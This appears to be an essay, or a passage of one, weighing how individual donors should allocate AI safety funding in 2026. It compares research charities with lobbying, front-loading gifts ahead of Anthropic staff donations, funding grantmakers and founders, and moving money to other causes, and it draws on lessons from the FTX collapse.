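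The last reason is that the whole field is underfunded. Coefficient estimated that philanthropy to limit climate change ($9–15 billion in 2023) was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety in 2024. The ratio would be closer to five to eight on Manifund's figures for 2026. Underfunding makes every donor's dollars more valuable, including Good Ventures', so it can't explain why an outside donor would do better than Good Ventures.

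The claim also depends on a baseline that changes. As Good Ventures gives more, its marginal grant should get worse, so the same recommendation would look better by comparison without doing any more good. Coefficient wants more donors to take its advice, but it has not published a list of its recommendations with its estimates. Donors could ask to see the estimate for each proposed grant, and ask what Good Ventures would do if they declined.

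### Core safety groups that still want money

Some people think the safest choice is still to give more to the best-known safety groups. Scott, a commenter who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, said in 2026 that Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million well. Scott couldn't see why Coefficient Giving would need more grantmakers when it could just fund those five groups.

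Luke Muehlhauser's reply is useful to outside donors because it separates the reasons a good group might be short of money. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser listed four:

- The group wants to diversify, and money from other donors is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- It could do some good with more money, but too little to meet Coefficient's standard.
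- It has found new ways to spend money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for someone to have time to consider a larger grant.

An outside donor can help a lot in the first case. In the last two, the donor mostly provides money sooner than Coefficient would have, which is worth doing if the group would otherwise delay hiring. A donor should hesitate in the second case, although Coefficient's standard could be wrong. Donors usually can't tell the four cases apart, but the group often can, so donors should ask what it has applied for and what answer it got.

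### Moving from research to lobbying

The most forceful advice for donors to change their giving is to stop funding research charities and pay for lobbying instead. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* contrasts the more than $100 million that the technology industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which it calls the biggest 501(c)(4) group in AI safety. Its main argument is that AI companies can ignore any safety technique that slows them down unless a law requires it.

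The comparison exaggerates the gap, since large technology companies also lobby about taxes, competition and many other issues. OpenAI is a fairer comparison, but it still spent $2.99 million, almost ten times as much as the Action Fund.

The essay also calculates the tax savings a donor gives up. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity in 2026 can deduct all but the first $25,000. At 35%, that saves $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750. The essay recommends giving that smaller amount to a lobbying group. This costs the donor the same, but the lobbying group receives a third less than the charity would have, so lobbying must do at least 1.52 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

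The tax advantage of giving to charities can disappear for smaller gifts. Someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 gets no federal deduction, because only giving above 0.5% of income is deductible. Lobbying would have to be only slightly more effective than research to be the better choice for that donor.

For the essay, the author searched Coefficient Giving's list of 158 grants for 2025 and found three for policy. A commenter pointed out several more, including grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security, and the author agreed that the search had been too crude. The newly named groups were all charities, though, so the correction didn't reveal much more money for lobbying. The author had found only one large grant to a lobbying group, $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024.

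Dickens objected that an organization's legal form matters less than the kind of work it does. Several charities campaign publicly about the dangers of AI, and big funders avoid them as well. A donor who gives to one of these charities keeps the tax deduction and still funds neglected work.

Political money has also grown since 2025. Anthropic seeded Public First Action with $20 million, about 65 times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* (2026) reports that Public First Action also passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs. Because some of the money is hidden, nobody can say exactly how neglected political work is. But an AI company's money might not fund lobbying against that company's interests, and smaller groups were still looking for donors in late 2025. *AI policy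 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* lists the Secure AI Project, the Action Fund and PauseAI US among them.

Even when advocacy groups are short of money, more funding may not get laws passed. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, closed after running out of support. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* attributes the closure to funders who prefer research and hold advocacy to an unreasonably high standard, but also to the group's own hiring mistakes. Lobbying can also backfire by making AI safety look like the cause of one party or one company. On balance, the case for funding advocacy is strong when a group has capable staff and no large funder will support it, but weaker as a general rule for every donor.

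### Giving before Anthropic's staff do

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who has long given away half his income, considered dipping into his savings to give more. His *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) explains why with an example. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and you have $200,000 to give. You could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. Giving the second $100,000 now would raise this year's funding by 9%, while holding it until next year would raise that year's by only 1%. Early money can also help the charity hire and plan, so that it can use the later money well.

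Under the logarithmic model, donors should give now if they expect the field's funding to grow faster than their investments. Kaufman's advice turned out well by that standard, because private funding more than tripled in 2026, and a donor who waited a year would have needed to triple their money to do as much good. But most of the growth came from Coefficient Giving and other existing funders, and hardly any came from Anthropic's staff, the donors Kaufman had in mind.

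Kaufman warned that Anthropic might fail, that going public might take years and that its staff might want to fund other things. The company has since gone public, and most of its staff can start giving on a large scale in spring 2027, so donors who agree with Kaufman have until then to act.

The argument works only for charities that the later donors will support. Anthropic's staff may give generously to technical research but little to campaigns for limits on their own company. A group that runs such a campaign could be as short of money in 2028 as it is now, so its supporters have less reason to give soon and may even want to save some money for it. Another reason to save a little, according to Todd, is that large AI alignment projects that use a lot of computing might one day absorb far more money than today's groups can.

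### Building organisations and training grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's staff say AI safety is short of people who can find and assess projects, and of founders who can start them. Muehlhauser estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. With one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually go unspent for another year.

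That figure overstates the job's value, because a delay doesn't destroy all of a grant's value. If waiting a year reduced a grant's value by a tenth, speeding up $30 million by a year would be worth $3 million, which is still a great deal for one person's work. The benefit is larger if the opportunity would disappear during the delay. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company with other job offers. They started an organisation instead, and probably wouldn't have if the money had come more slowly.

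New organisations are even scarcer than grantmakers in some areas. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* suggests that perhaps most of the activities that would help have no significant project working on them. Its examples include policy work in important countries that funders have neglected, and software that AI companies need for better security. A programme called Project Tailwind now looks for founders to work on problems that nobody has taken responsibility for.

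Helping to start new organisations takes a lot of staff time per dollar at first. Coefficient Giving's chief executive thinks the effort can be worthwhile in the long run, since many of its best grants went to organisations it first had to find a founder for. The neglectedness calculation leaves out this kind of grant. A new organisation gives funders another opportunity, so the next dollar can do more good even while total funding rises.

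The main objection is that a funder who thinks up the project, finds the founder and pays the salaries will get an organisation that shares its opinions. The chief executive acknowledges a version of this problem, in which a funder treats grantees almost as subcontractors. A donor who wants more variety could pay for a grantmaker outside Coefficient, or let several experienced researchers each distribute a small budget part-time. One critic who suggested candidates to Coefficient found that many would like to make grants part-time but wouldn't give up research to do it full-time.

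Scott's doubt applies here too, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to distribute millions without years of training. Muehlhauser answers that these people mostly choose among applications, whereas Coefficient wants staff who can work out a strategy and find founders. Scott and Muehlhauser can both be right, since the two jobs are so different. Part-time evaluators may be good enough for a donor who only wants to fund existing groups.

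### Moving to other causes

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) recommends broadening the movement's work on AI instead of just putting more resources into conventional safety. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, wants more people to work on the welfare of AI systems, the character developers give them, AI's effects on how people reason, concentration of power and the governance of space.

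The argument is about people as much as money. MacAskill points out that technical safety has MATS and other fellowships, and that some employers pay newcomers around $1 million a year including shares. The other subjects have almost no training programmes. A donor could fund a first fellowship on the concentration of power for a small fraction of what technical safety receives, and a talented person might make more difference there than as another applicant to a famous laboratory.

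A subject can be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it. Digital minds already has several interested funders, but it is hard to say what a good result on the governance of space would look like within five years. Small grants to find out seem more sensible than moving a large sum into the field.

Donors could also leave AI for global health or animal welfare, but some of the new AI money has reached global health too. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving promised $1 billion to the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), Coefficient conceded that GiveWell's marginal grants would become less cost-effective, and that donors who moved their money elsewhere would to some degree be "perfectly rational".

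This is a clear case of crowding out, and the large donor predicted it. That doesn't make the gift a mistake. In *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026), the head of a charity that GiveWell has funded expects the money to improve and perhaps save millions of lives, but acknowledges being optimistic as a possible beneficiary. But a donor who moves from AI safety to global health because Moskovitz and Tuna fund so much AI safety work will find that they are major funders of global health too.

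Whether a donor should move money out of AI safety depends on how much better than the alternative they thought it was in 2025. If they thought it was ten times as good, it would still be about three times as good after falling to 31% of its 2025 value, but if it seemed only slightly better, even the mildest estimate of the fall would favour moving. Few donors know that ratio to within a factor of two, so the growth in funding should mainly change the minds of those who were already close to indifferent.

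### Careers built on money that vanished

Advice to expand quickly has gone badly before. In 2022 FTX's promises seemed to double the money available for AI safety. People left jobs, including well-paid ones that had let them donate, to start new organisations. When FTX collapsed, funding fell back to roughly its earlier level, but more people were competing for it, so grants became harder to get. Some who remember that year guess that hundreds of people may have made career choices they regretted.

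By April 2022, sudden wealth had already begun to change how people behaved. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes complaints from that month that applicants were pretending to care about a cause to win grants, and that a fellowship offered teenagers $50,000 with no conditions. Effective altruists had only started to discuss this when the money disappeared. The essay raises the concern that the same habits never quite went away and that AI wealth could make them worse.

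One reply was that no preparation is needed, because billionaires such as Moskovitz and Tallinn manage their own giving and Anthropic's billionaires will probably do the same. That may be true of the founders, but it is less reassuring for someone who leaves a secure job because thousands of employees are expected to donate.

Coefficient Giving's current grants are safer than FTX's promises because they come from an established fortune and often cover two or three years. Anthropic's pledges are less certain, and people planning careers shouldn't count on them as income. Before leaving a job, they could ask how many months of salaries the new employer already has in the bank, and whether its other donors would keep it going if the largest one left.

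Funders can take on more of the risk. They can pay for a new organisation's first two or three years upfront, and promise staff enough notice and money to find other work if the funder doesn't renew the grant. One contributor to the discussion suggested that groups that might have to criticise their donors' companies should have reserves that last longer and some independent protection against losing a grant. Another proposed that applicants show useful work they have already done on the problem. This would discourage people mainly interested in the money, but would also shut out some beginners.
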